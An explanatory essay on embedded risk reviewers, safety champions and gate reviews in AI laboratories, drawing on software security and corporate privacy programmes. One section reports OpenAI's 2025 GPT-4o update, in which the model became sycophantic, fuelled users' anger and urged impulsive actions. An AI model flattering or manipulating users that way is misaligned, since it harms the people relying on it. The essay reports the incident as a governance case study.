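# Embedded risk reviewers and safety champions inside AI research teams

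## What embedded reviewers and champions do, and what independence means

Embedded reviewers and champions check the risks of a team's research from inside the team. An embedded reviewer works for the organisation's risk function but sits with the researchers day to day. A champion is one of the researchers, who has some extra training in safety, security or privacy and looks after that subject part-time. The more familiar alternative is a gate review, where work stops at a fixed point until someone outside the team approves it.

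Researchers at an AI laboratory make many small decisions that a central board never hears about, and the proposals that do reach the board have to wait. Someone inside the team hears about more of these decisions, and sooner, but may stop objecting after a year of working closely with the team, which scholars of regulation call capture. Few AI laboratories have published results on either role, so most of the evidence comes from organisations that tried something similar earlier, such as software companies, banks and an aircraft manufacturer.

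### One decision under each kind of review

Companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In spring 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concluded that this signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model fuelled users' anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began a full withdrawal three days later.

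If a laboratory with a gate wants to add such a signal, the researchers write up the proposal, submit it to the board and wait. Board members may know a lot about reward signals, and they have no obligations to the team, but they depend on the team's own description of the change. If the gate comes just before launch, they also don't see the change until training is finished, when rejecting it is expensive.

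An embedded reviewer would hear of the idea at a planning meeting, perhaps before anyone had written code. The reviewer could ask that afternoon what kinds of answers earn a thumbs-up, and suggest testing for flattery alongside the training, while work continues. If the reviewer wants to stop the run and the research lead does not, the reviewer has to escalate, which means taking the matter to someone else.

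A champion might be the person writing the code for the signal, and so know about doubts that are never written down. But the champion has a few hours a week for the role and less practice in spotting this kind of problem, and the colleague they would have to contradict may write their next appraisal.

OpenAI's account also illustrates a risk of relying on insiders alone. Each change had looked beneficial individually, and the harm may have come from combining them. A reviewer embedded with the team that built the user-feedback signal could have examined that signal thoroughly and still missed the problem, while someone testing the combined model at the end had at least a chance of catching it.

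### The three lines

Risk managers usually place such roles using the "three lines" model, which spread through banking after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) describes how an AI company could adopt it. The first line does the work and is responsible for its risks. In a medium-sized laboratory, it consists of research project leads and, above them, executives such as the chief scientific officer. The second line advises, monitors and challenges the first. Schuett puts the risk management team here, along with the legal and compliance team. The third line, internal audit, checks the other two and reports to the board of directors.

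Under this scheme, an embedded reviewer is second line even when seated with the research team, and a champion is first line even when well trained. A gate can belong to either line, because the board that runs it may include risk staff or senior research managers.

Safety researchers are the people most likely to work beside an AI team, but they are harder to classify. Schuett advises companies not to give second-line duties to technical safety, ethics, policy or governance teams, and observes that such teams rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends Schuett's scheme but allows technical safety and security teams in the second line, and has that line report to the board or the board's risk committee. A safety researcher who moves to sit with an AI team therefore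 becomes an embedded reviewer only if the company also gives that person the job of challenging the team and a manager outside it.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's main international body, loosened the model in a 2020 revision. It wrote that first- and second-line roles "may be blended or separated", even within one individual, because the lines describe roles rather than positions on an organisation chart. This fits champions rather well, because they do some second-line work while remaining first-line employees. It also makes the second line somewhat less reassuring, since a person may now be advising on the risks of their own project.

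The IIA also said that members of the second line are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their advice feeds into management's decisions. Reporting directly to the board can give them some independence, but only internal audit is fully independent. It maintains that independence by staying out of management decisions and declining to vouch for activities it has recently run. An embedded reviewer can therefore be more or less independent, depending on the arrangement.

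There is little evidence that the three lines model reduces risk. Schuett found no high-quality study of the question, although 75% of respondents in a large 2015 survey of internal auditors said their organisations followed the model. Schuett cites critics who say that second-line staff sit too close to the profit-seekers and pick up their appetite for risk. They also say these staff lack the expertise to challenge the first line and may not realise they see only what it shows them. Embedding reviewers in research teams ought to improve their expertise and access, but it ought also to make them more likely to adopt the team's appetite for risk.

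Most AI companies have not developed their risk governance far enough to face this problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers and gave a median of 20% for risk governance. No developer had a central function coordinating all its AI risk management, and seven scored 10% or below for functions that can challenge management. Only Anthropic had a dedicated executive risk post, its Responsible Scaling Officer, and the assessors could not tell whether that officer made decisions (first line) or challenged them (second line). Research on the subject is also thin. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) left governance out of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* to keep their survey manageable. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to allocate responsibility for assessing their risk processes but, according to *How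 frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), lets them choose the structure.

### Why gates slow down

The delay at a gate follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose proposals reach a board at random, λ of them a week on average, and the board can review μ a week, one at a time. In the simplest queueing model, the mean time a proposal spends in the system, waiting and review together, is

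W = 1 / (μ − λ)

The formula holds only while λ stays below μ; otherwise the queue grows without limit. It also assumes that review times vary randomly, with many short ones and a few long ones.

If a board can review 20 proposals a week and 18 arrive, the delay W is 1/(20 − 18), or half a week. If 19.8 arrive, W is 1/(20 − 19.8), or five weeks. This 10% rise in submissions makes the delay ten times as long and raises the average number of proposals in the system from nine to 99. Researchers therefore face long waits when a board is almost always busy, even though such a board looks efficient.

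A laboratory whose only complaint is delay could start by making the board slightly bigger. Raising capacity from 20 to 22, with arrivals still at 19.8, brings the mean time back under half a week.

Embedding does not shorten a queue by itself. If the original board is divided into ten embedded reviewers, each able to handle two proposals a week from a team that produces 1.8, the formula gives each team a mean time of five weeks, compared with half a week for the undivided board. Each review takes one person longer than it took the whole board, and a proposal can wait in one team's queue while another team's reviewer is idle. Embedding can still help because the team can keep working during the review, and a reviewer who already knows the project needs less time for each question. If each reviewer can handle four proposals a week instead of two, the mean time drops to about 0.45 weeks.

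### Seeing, recognising and acting

A fast review is of little use if it misses the problem. For a review to succeed, the reviewer has to see the relevant fact, recognise it as a problem, and get the work changed or stopped. Each number below is the chance of completing a step after completing the one before, so multiplying the chances for the three steps gives the chance of success. The numbers are invented and show only how the steps combine.

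| Arrangement | Sees | Recognises | Acts | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate review | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Embedded reviewer | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Champion | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

The gate in this example has expert members with real power, but they don't hear about most problems. The embedded reviewer hears about nearly all of them and gets action on half of those they recognise, which makes the reviewer slightly more effective than the gate. The reviewer's chance of both hearing about a problem and recognising it is 0.72. If their chance of then acting fell below 0.45, the product would be lower than the gate's 0.324 and the laboratory would do better with the gate. A little capture is enough to cause that drop. If the reviewer could act as reliably as the board, at 0.90, the product would be 0.65, twice the gate's.

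Champions who rarely win an argument with the research lead may still be useful if they alert the board to problems. Training that raised a champion's chance of recognizing a problem from 0.50 to 0.80 would raise the champion's overall chance of success only to 0.30, still slightly below the gate's. But if tips from champions raised the board's chance of seeing a problem from 0.40 to 0.60, the gate's chance of success would rise to 0.49.

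OpenAI's handling of sycophancy failed after the first step. Before the launch, some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not made that work part of its deployment process. Managers weighed the testers' unease against good results from a small user trial, and they launched. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call" and promised to block launches on qualitative evidence even when the metrics look good, which amounts to raising the third number. The testers were experienced model designers making pre-launch checks, so the case doesn't test embedded reviewers or champions, but it does show that people can notice something wrong without changing the outcome.

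### Independence as effective challenge

Bank regulators include this last step in their definition of independence. Banks use quantitative models to price loans and measure risk, and in 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), told them how to control those models. The guiding principle of the Federal Reserve's letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), was "effective challenge", which it defines as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

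The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017, and its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) describes the incentives, competence and influence that challengers need. Challengers have stronger incentives when they are separate from the developers and when pay and corporate culture support their work. The regulators suggested tying reviewers' appraisals to the quality of their reviews. Competence covers both technical skill and familiarity with the business that uses the model. Influence comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and backing from senior management.

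Separation helps with incentives but may leave reviewers less familiar with the work. "Independence is not an end in itself", the regulators wrote, and banks should judge it by actions and outcomes. A record of cases where validation led the bank to change a model would demonstrate influence. By that standard, a reviewer with a perfect reporting line but no such cases has shown little evidence of independence.

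The text is also relevant to champions, though the regulators were writing about the developers and users of bank models. They warned that users tend to question whatever affects their own measured performance or pay, but are less likely to challenge a result that favours them. Even so, developers and users may be the best people to do some of the checking, provided an independent party critically reviews their work and does further checks. A laboratory could follow the same rule by letting champions do first reviews and having risk staff go over them.

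The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC, replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge but calls for expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and the standing and influence to effect change. It drops the passages on reviewers' pay and appraisal, and ties the quality of validation to the rigour of the review rather than to organisational structure. Banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. Generative and agentic AI fall outside its scope, though the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a coming request for information on how banks use them. SR 11-7's 2011 wording is still more useful for judging an embedded reviewer, because it names things that an employer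 can change.

You can check those things in any industry, starting with who employs, pays and appraises the reviewer. Managers call a reporting line "solid" if it includes these powers over the reviewer and "dotted" if it only requires the reviewer to keep the other party informed. A reviewer with a solid line to the research lead and a dotted line to the risk function is, for most practical purposes, the research lead's employee.

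Reviewers also differ in what they may stop, for how long, and who can overrule them. Placing them in the second line does not settle these questions. Schuett counts a company's lawyers as second line if they only advise, and as first line if they have decision power and are themselves responsible for compliance.

Finally, a reviewer's independence depends on whom they can escalate to. If they can escalate only through the executive who wants the model released, they can do little more than register an objection. If they can take the objection to the board's risk committee, it will be heard by people who did not set the launch date.

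## Security advisers and security champions at software companies

Microsoft tried both roles in the early 2000s and also kept a gate. Attackers were exploiting weaknesses in its products, especially its web server, Internet Information Services (IIS), which the research firm Gartner advised companies to stop using. Bill Gates responded with a memo to all employees on January 15, 2002, according to CyBOK's *Secure Software Lifecycle*, part of a reference work on cyber security. Early that year, the teams building Windows Server 2003 and several other products held "security pushes", in which everyone focused on finding weaknesses in nearly finished code.

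The emergency effort grew into a standard process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which Microsoft made company policy in 2004. Michael Howard, a Microsoft security manager, told eWEEK that it was mandatory for about 90% of the products the company shipped. The exceptions included "The Magic School Bus", a series of games for young children.

### Advisers and the final review at Microsoft

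*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the role of the security adviser, or "security buddy". When a product team starts planning a new version, it asks the central security team to assign an adviser. The adviser reviews the plans, suggests changes and explains what the team must complete before release. These requirements depend on the product's size, complexity and risk. The adviser remains the team's contact until release and tells its managers whether the security work is on schedule, so that they hear about problems early.

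This is close to embedded review, since the adviser belongs to the central team but follows the product from start to finish. But Microsoft chose to keep the central team small and expected advisers to help developers solve security problems themselves. The contact Lipner and Howard describe is frequent, but less than sitting with the team every day.

The product team also needs its own security lead. In *How Do They Do It?*, Howard advises companies to nominate one or more people to lead on security, keep up with new attacks and press developers to follow secure practices. Companies now expect much the same from a security champion.

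Two to six months before the software is complete, the central team carries out a Final Security Review. The product team fills in a questionnaire covering points such as whether a component accepts connections from users who have not logged in. A member of the central team interviews the developers, and reviewers re-examine bugs that the developers had judged irrelevant to security. For a major release, the reviewers also try to break into the software. If they succeed often, Lipner and Howard want the product team to revisit its earlier work and find out why it missed so much, instead of just fixing the vulnerabilities the reviewers found.

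By the time of this review, an adviser from Microsoft's central team had followed the product for months and could use that knowledge to set the scope, which made the review less dependent on the product team's own account. The review was independent of the product team, but the central team was judging work that it had advised on. If an adviser had accepted a weak design at the start, a reviewer who rejected it would also be criticising a colleague.

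### Why the fall in vulnerabilities says little about advisers

Howard reports that security defects fell by about 50 to 60% when teams followed the SDL. Lipner and Howard counted security bulletins, the notices Microsoft issues about vulnerabilities in released software. They compared the first year of Windows Server 2003 with the first year of Windows 2000, which Microsoft had built without the SDL. For SQL Server 2000 and Exchange 2000, they compared equal periods before and after an update that followed a security push. They report significant improvements for all three products. Microsoft issued only one bulletin in two years for the new version of IIS, the web server that Gartner had warned against.

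These results are encouraging, but they mostly come from before the adviser system was fully in place. Windows Server 2003 had already reached its testing stage when its security push began, and the SQL Server and Exchange pushes came before updates to products already in use. Microsoft set out the advisers' duties later, when it formalised the SDL. The early figures are therefore better evidence for an intensive campaign late in development than for an adviser who joins at the planning stage.

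The advisers' effect would be hard to isolate even with later figures, because Microsoft changed so much else. It trained its engineers every year, gave them tools that scan code for common errors, and required threat modelling, in which designers work out how someone might attack each component. No group of products received all of this without an adviser, so there is no comparison group. The central team ranked threat modelling as the most useful part of the process, though Lipner and Howard describe this ranking as anecdotal.

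Bulletins are also an imperfect measure of security because they count the weaknesses that Microsoft has learned about and announced, and that number depends partly on how hard outsiders are looking. Microsoft had no formal severity ratings when it released Windows 2000, so it rated the older bulletins in retrospect. Lipner and Howard thought it "premature" to make conclusive claims. Howard was less cautious. His answer to whether the SDL works was "a resounding Yes!", though he was assessing a process he had helped design.

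### Why companies added champions

A central security team rarely has enough people to give every product an adviser. Asthana, Ifland and colleagues, writing for the industry group SAFECode, describe a common result in which a development team asks for an exception from its risk assessment the day before release because a customer is waiting, and the head of product security agrees. Developers also come to see the security staff as "bad cops" and resist giving them a say in planning. Champions are supposed to help with both problems because they are already in the team and their colleagues know them.

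Some companies put security specialists into the teams instead. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022), which drew on industry webinars, lists both this arrangement and security champions as good practice. It recommends mixed teams where developers are unwilling to take responsibility for security or where it is unclear who is responsible. It recommends champions to improve communication between developers and the security team.

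Champions are attractive because companies have few security specialists relative to developers. Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023), an edition of the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) industry survey of security practices, covered 130 companies. Together they had about 3,600 central security staff and 7,500 champions for about 270,000 developers, or one specialist for every 75 developers and one champion for every 36.

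The champions add less labour than those figures suggest. If each specialist spends 40 hours a week on security and each champion spends four, the specialists provide 144,000 hours a week and the champions 30,000. Champions who spend four hours a week on security must therefore be valuable mainly because they know the code and hear about decisions early.

Companies disagree about how much time the role needs. SAFECode recommends making it a primary responsibility, ideally full-time or nearly so. At that level the 7,500 champions would provide close to 300,000 hours, but they would have little time left for the development work that makes them insiders. Bouvet, a Norwegian consultancy, lets each champion contribute as much time as they can. This makes recruiting easier, but champions will probably cut back on security work first when a deadline approaches.

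Interviews in Germany with 19 managers, architects and developers at 12 companies suggest that this is a real danger (Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter, 2025, *Challenges in Developing Secure Software*). The study was about software security in general rather than champions, but several interviewees said that companies without enough experts gave security tasks to employees who lacked the knowledge for them, and that these employees were often severely overworked. One manager said that a developer "cannot do everything on the side as a secondary activity". Another wanted a full-time security specialist on the team, which is closer to an embedded reviewer.

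### Volunteers and assigned champions at Visma

Visma, a Norwegian software group of around 145 companies, chose security champions partly because its teams manage themselves. According to an account published by Agile Alliance (2020), a compliance-driven programme imposed from above would not suit such teams. Visma wanted security to become part of each team's routine. Small teams rarely had a security specialist, so a team member would take on the job of promoting security.

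Nguyen-Duc, Cruzes and colleagues surveyed 73 of Visma's security champions and interviewed 11 people for *Facilitating Security Champions in Software Projects* (2023). Champions who had volunteered and champions the company had appointed differed notably in their motivation and in how they described their tasks. The champions did many different things, and the company had trouble onboarding, training and communicating with them.

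The difference between volunteers and assigned champions makes it hard for a central security team to judge its coverage. Even with one champion in every team, the teams get quite different services if one champion reviews designs and another forwards security news. Someone has to specify what every champion must do and check that they do it.

Champions can volunteer or be assigned, and neither method is obviously better. Volunteers are likely to be interested in security, but they may come disproportionately from teams that already take it seriously. Assignment can reach teams with no volunteers, which in an AI laboratory might be the ones that most need a champion, but it risks giving the job to someone who doesn't want it. Asthana and colleagues mention senior developers who are "voluntold" to help after an audit finding or a customer's request, and say that such improvised arrangements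 usually struggle or fail.

In the *Security Champions Guide* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, one company describes asking its champions to prepare short lessons for each other. The champions put a lot of work into the lessons, and some repeated them for their own development teams, which is a plausible way for knowledge to reach developers whom the central team never meets. The organisers reported that champions took much more responsibility for security after they started teaching, though this is their own impression.

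Lack of knowledge may not be the main obstacle, though. In *Care and Feeding of Your Security Champion* (2021), Jaatun and Cruzes observe that teams often give security activities low priority or do not see why they are relevant to the project. A well-trained champion would still have to persuade the team to spend time on security.

Visma writes that "empowered champions will change the behaviour of the entire team", a claim the survey cannot confirm. A survey of champions can show what they do and what gets in their way, but showing that their teams' software became safer would require a comparison with teams that had no champion. The researchers also had close ties to Visma. Monica Iovan, one of the four authors, promotes the champions on the company's website, and Cruzes had used Visma as a field site for years. These ties probably gave the researchers better access but made them less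 detached.

### Five teams at an e-commerce company

In *Security Champions Without Support*, Gutfleisch, Schöps and colleagues (2023) followed the appointment of security champions at a large e-commerce company with five software development teams. They assessed how far each team had adopted recommended security practices and conducted 15 interviews with champions and developers.

The assessment used the Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), which OWASP maintains. An assessor asks what an organisation or team does in five areas (governance, design, implementation, verification and operations) and scores each out of 3. The design score covers threat modelling, security requirements and whether developers reuse secure designs. In an OWASP SAMM benchmark of many organisations, the average for design was 1.5, the second-highest of the five.

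A SAMM score measures practices rather than results, so a team could score high for threat modelling and still overlook the threat that matters. OWASP SAMM's *SAMM Benchmark Updates* warns that scores from outside assessments vary with the assessor's skill, and that scores from self-assessments vary with both skill and honesty. The model is still useful for comparing teams inside one company, because it can show whether a champion's team has started doing what the champion is supposed to encourage.

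At the e-commerce company, adoption varied widely between the five teams. The champions differed in their knowledge of security and their commitment to the role, but they agreed that the company's security experts and management gave them too little support. Gutfleisch and colleagues concluded that appointing individuals is not enough, and that changing how developers work requires commitment from the whole organisation, including resources.

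With five teams, it is hard to know whether the better champions produced the better teams. A team may have scored well because its champion was knowledgeable, because its manager cared about security and had also picked a knowledgeable champion, or because its product was easier to secure. Champions in all the teams reported a lack of support, so that alone cannot explain the differences between teams. The lack of support might explain why appointing champions did not bring the weaker teams up to the level of the others.

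The complaint about experts also matters to companies that hope champions will replace central staff. A champion who notices something odd in a login system has to ask someone whether it is dangerous, and if the experts are too busy to answer, the champion must guess or let it go. Microsoft's advisers provided this kind of help, and Lipner and Howard considered the central team's availability a key factor in making the SDL work. A company that appoints champions because it has too few experts may find that the champions need more of the experts' time.

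### What BSIMM shows about champions

BSIMM covers many more companies than either study, though it began in 2008 with nine. Its assessors interview a company's staff and record which security activities they observe. The company's score is the number of activities observed, out of 126 in the 2023 edition. In that edition, 80 of the 130 companies (62%) had champions. In the next, the figure was 67 of 121 (55%), according to Black Duck's *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, a 2025 data sheet. The drop may reflect changes in membership rather than companies giving up on champions. Of the 23 companies that joined for the 2023 edition, 57% had no champions.

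Companies with security champions score higher. In 2023, more than 80% of the highest-scoring fifth of companies had champions, compared with 20% of the lowest-scoring fifth. A highlighted passage in the same report gives 88% and 38% instead, and Information Security Buzz quotes 90% and 32% from the next edition. The exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large in all three pairs.

Synopsys, which then ran the survey, said that starting a champions programme has "a measurable impact" on a company's score, and that companies with one scored 25% higher on average. But according to the survey report, there wasn't enough data to say "which is the cause and which is the effect", and older security programmes both score higher and are more likely to have champions.

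A made-up example shows how much difference age could make. Suppose there are 100 old programmes that average 60 activities and 100 young ones that average 30, and that champions have no effect at all. If 80 of the old programmes and 40 of the young ones have champions, the average score with champions is

(80 × 60 + 40 × 30) / 120 = 50

and the average without them is

(20 × 60 + 60 × 30) / 80 = 37.5

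Companies with champions score a third higher, which is more than the gap Synopsys reported, even though the champions did nothing.

Following the same companies over time removes only some of this problem. BSIMM assessors had visited 49 of the 130 companies at least twice, on average almost three years apart. Among these 49, the number with champions rose from 13 to 37, and the average score rose by 40%. But the number that had published a security process also rose, from 25 to 43, and the number with a security policy rose from 21 to 40. A company that decides to spend more on security is likely to do all of these things at once. BSIMM also counts having champions as an activity, although this adds only one point to the score.

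The companies in the survey are not typical either. Its founders sought out organisations with a reputation for effective software security, and Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026) still describes the model as based on "successful" initiatives. A company that appointed champions, saw no benefit and lost interest in measuring its security would probably not appear in the survey. The score, like SAMM's, counts what companies do, so even a proven effect on it would not show that the software had fewer vulnerabilities.

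### Champions when AI writes the code

Security champions are useful partly because they wrote the code or sit near the person who did. A developer who has written a login system by hand knows which parts were rushed. This advantage shrinks when a language model writes the code, because the champion may first see it at the same time as any other reviewer.

Volume is also a problem. Suppose a champion can check ten changes a week and the team produces eight. In the simple queueing model used earlier for review boards, each change takes half a week on average to get through review. If AI tools double the team's output to 16, the backlog grows by six changes every week. Black Duck argues that manual review "simply cannot keep pace" with this kind of development and recommends automated controls. It sells such tools, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the arithmetic supports its claim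 about manual review.

AI-generated code may also make problems harder to recognise. Jason Schmitt, Black Duck's chief executive, warns of an "illusion of correctness", in which polished code conceals serious flaws. A champion who has learned to check messy code more carefully can't rely on that cue when all the code looks tidy.

In the survey's sixteenth edition, which covered 111 organisations (Black Duck, 2026), the use of risk rankings to decide where AI-generated code is safe to deploy had risen by 12%, and the use of custom rules in automated code review to catch errors typical of AI had risen by 10%. Short lessons given when a developer needs them were replacing multi-day courses, and 29% more organisations were offering security expertise through open collaboration channels, where any developer can ask a question.

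These changes suggest a different job for champions. They could help decide which components are allowed to contain generated code that no human has read, since they know what data each component handles and who can reach it. They could also turn mistakes they have seen into rules that the automated reviewer applies to every change. But an open channel to specialists might make some champions unnecessary, if developers can get a good answer there as easily as from a colleague. The survey's figures on AI-generated code cover changes in tools and methods, not how well champions do in any of these roles.

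### Have champions stopped anything?

There is reasonable evidence that champions can spread knowledge, but little evidence that they get teams to change risky work when the teams would rather continue. In its description of the role, SAFECode says that champions may take problems to the security team and to management, and that they are responsible for ensuring their team's work passes its security gates. It also says that champions keep security from "becoming a blocker for product release".

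A champion can keep a release on schedule by raising a problem early, when the team can fix it in an afternoon, or by keeping quiet about a problem found the day before release. A manager who judges the programme by release dates cannot tell the two apart.

Whether a champion speaks up depends on psychological safety as well as permission to escalate. Psychological safety is the shared belief that people in a team can take risks with each other without being punished. Hocke and Cano stress it in *Security Champions*, a talk given from the viewpoints of a champion and a security engineer. It matters more to a champion than to an adviser, because an adviser who annoys the developers still has a job in the central security team.

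Microsoft's gate, the Final Security Review, is the clearest example of a review changing a product. Lipner and Howard write that it significantly affected the default configuration of Windows Server 2003, the settings customers received when they installed it. Howard says the review ends with a decision to release the software or rework parts of it, but he doesn't say who decides when the product team and the security team disagree. Other companies have kept gates too. In BSIMM's 2023 edition, 91% of the companies had security checkpoints, far more than had champions.

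An AI laboratory could collect better evidence fairly easily by appointing champions in a randomly chosen half of its research teams, keeping the same review gate for every team, and counting the problems that reviewers find in each half. Choosing teams at random would prevent differences in their enthusiasm from biasing the comparison, which neither BSIMM nor a survey of volunteers can do. If reviewers found fewer problems in the teams with champions, that would suggest the champions were getting problems fixed earlier, provided that the reviewers did not know which teams had champions. Otherwise, they might check those teams' work less carefully.

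The laboratory would also need a record of disagreements, listing what the champion objected to, what the research lead wanted and what the team did. Bank regulators asked for something similar when they told banks to judge reviewers by the changes they produce. The record should include objections that the team settled without escalating them, because a good champion may rarely need to go to management.

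## Privacy staff and privacy champions in product teams

Companies that handle personal data have placed privacy specialists in product teams for much the same reasons that Microsoft assigned security advisers to its teams. Researchers disagree about how well this works. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, professors at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that companies protect privacy best when trained staff work inside business units and join projects early. Ari Waldman, a legal scholar and sociologist, argues that companies co-opt such staff, who end up making data collection easier.

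### What chief privacy officers reported

Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) was the first in-depth study of corporate privacy management since 1994. They interviewed chief privacy officers whose peers considered them industry leaders. They told the legal scholar Daniel Solove that they conducted more than 100 interviews in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the UK for their 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*. They also spoke to regulators and to some engineers at the same companies.

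The leading American and German companies had a senior privacy officer with access to the board, and privacy staff spread through their business units. According to the officers, whose accounts are summarised in *Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman, 2018), these staff could spot problems early because they were closer to the work than the chief privacy officer, and some reported to both the chief and the head of their unit.

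In a 2013 blog post, *The Modern Privacy Function*, Mulligan and Bamberger wrote that daily privacy work "requires trusted insider status, not independence". One interviewee told them that "you can't get in the tent if you are totally independent". But the interviewee was describing privacy work in US federal agencies, which don't rely on advertising revenue. An insider at a company that sells targeted ads is likely to face more pressure than one at a federal agency.

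The two professors still wanted the chief privacy officer to be independent. A specialist who loses an argument in a business unit can then escalate it to someone with the board's attention.

Their most striking evidence is Yahoo. In 2004 the company gave the Chinese government information about the identity of a dissident journalist, Shi Tao, who went to prison as a result. Several years later it fought the US National Security Agency in a secret court over demands for customer data. The law had not changed, but Yahoo had given its privacy staff more power and resources and had started a human rights programme. It had also faced a congressional hearing and lawsuits over the Shi Tao case, which might have changed its behaviour anyway. The case concerns how Yahoo responded to governments, so it offers little evidence about specialists in product teams.

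### What engineers remembered

Over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, Waldman interviewed nearly 80 engineers and other technologists, along with 14 lawyers at private firms. His 2018 article draws on about 40 of these interviews. He found roughly a third of his interviewees through referrals and others at technology conferences, and he does not claim that they are representative of the industry.

Several engineers had "never once" met a privacy specialist at work. Eleven interviewees remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined the company, in one case from a five-minute video. Many thought privacy meant encrypting data or giving users notice of how the company would use it. In-house lawyers told Waldman that they waited for design teams to approach them, which works poorly when designers don't recognise a privacy problem.

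This is good evidence that privacy programmes often fail to reach engineers, but engineers who never met a privacy specialist cannot show whether specialists who join a team are captured. In this article Waldman favoured mixed teams. At a large financial services firm, he found design teams that included a risk and security representative and a colleague from finance. The finance colleague changed one product's design by explaining how quickly people used it and how cluttered their desks were.

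Waldman suggests that a privacy specialist could influence a team in much the same way. This seems optimistic, because the finance colleague was helping the engineers build a product customers would like, while a privacy specialist often has to ask engineers to collect less data than they want.

He also blames high staff turnover, because people need time together before they trust each other enough to ask awkward questions. A laboratory that rotates its embedded reviewers every six months, for example, may prevent capture, but the reviewers may leave before the team trusts them enough to share its doubts.

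### How committed staff could help the other side

Waldman makes an argument about capture in his 2021 book, *Industry Unbound*. He spent nearly four years researching it by interviewing people in the industry, surveying privacy professionals, observing design work and reading internal procedures. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, he conducted 125 interviews.

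In Waldman's account, executives decide what the privacy staff work on, and mostly assign them user notices, data security and compliance paperwork. After enough of these assignments, the staff come to think that privacy consists of these tasks. Managers can also cut their budgets, put them under unsympathetic bosses or keep them away from design. Waldman calls this system a "coercive bureaucracy". Its staff can believe they are protecting users while their work helps the company collect more data.

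A reviewer who works in a separate privacy department and has no social ties to the product team could still be captured if the head of that department defines the job narrowly. A reporting line outside the team is therefore useful only if it leads to someone whose aims differ from the team's.

Waldman's evidence on motives is fairly strong. A head of product development told him that "too much privacy" would stop the company's products from giving people what they want, and a start-up executive said that more data meant more money. He contrasts the thousands of privacy professionals companies have hired with the products those companies still release. Microsoft, for example, has an experienced privacy team, yet Windows 10 tracks users' locations and travel routes. Privacy staff have not stopped large-scale data collection, but we can't tell from this example how much more data Windows would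 have collected without them.

### A disagreement about facts or about success?

Some of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers asked. A chief privacy officer can truthfully say that every business unit has a specialist even if an engineer in one of those units has never met one. In *Digging deeper into privacy on the ground*, published by the IAPP, the privacy profession's main association, Waldman says he is building on the earlier research. Solove endorsed both *Privacy on the Ground* and *Industry Unbound*. A researcher could resolve this part of the dispute by asking the chief, the specialists and the engineers at one company about the same product.

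The deeper disagreement is about what counts as success. Suppose the team behind a shopping app wants to keep every customer's location history for two years. An embedded specialist persuades them to keep it for 90 days, encrypt it and tell customers about it, and the app launches on time. Bamberger and Mulligan would probably call this a success because the specialist joined early and changed the design. Waldman might reply that the company still tracks its customers and can now say a privacy expert approved it.

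Which of them is right depends on what would have happened without the specialist. The specialist reduced the harm if the team would otherwise have kept two years of data, but made the tracking possible if executives would otherwise have dropped the feature for fear of a scandal. The interviews on either side cannot settle this because they do not compare similar products built with and without a specialist. A record of disagreements, like the one suggested for security champions, would help if it also listed the features that teams abandoned.

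### Twelve privacy champions

In *Privacy Champions in Software Teams*, Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea (2021) studied people who promote privacy from within software teams. They asked contacts, mailing lists and online groups to nominate colleagues, and interviewed 12 people for an average of 36 minutes each. Some people who saw the request said they could more easily have named a security champion. Eight of the 12 had an official title or role related to privacy or security, so the group included specialists as well as informal advocates.

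Eleven of the champions complained of indifference or hostility to privacy. Nine described conflicts with other priorities, such as deadlines, cost and performance, and eight said that privacy lacked agreed standards or metrics. The champions also had few tools. Some companies had automated checks that could block risky code, but most of these were designed to find security flaws, not privacy problems. The role could also be bad for a career, as one champion found that privacy work outside the official job description brought little recognition or pay.

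Ten of the 12 champions saw reviews of designs and code as a good opportunity to promote privacy. Champions generally thought developers learned more from these reviews than from general training. One said education seemed "more effective once they've had a review", because developers could see how the reviewers thought. This makes sense, since developers whose own design has a problem must work out how to fix it, while new employees who hear the same advice in their first week have no work to apply it to.

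The timing of privacy advice also mattered. One champion said that once a feature is finished, teams never adopt a more private way of building it, because they have moved on to something else. Another reported "a lot less fights" after the company began inviting teams to publish their specifications earlier. A former privacy architect described helping teams improve their designs and then asking them for less documentation at the privacy audit. This saves the teams time but makes the audit depend more on the architect's judgement.

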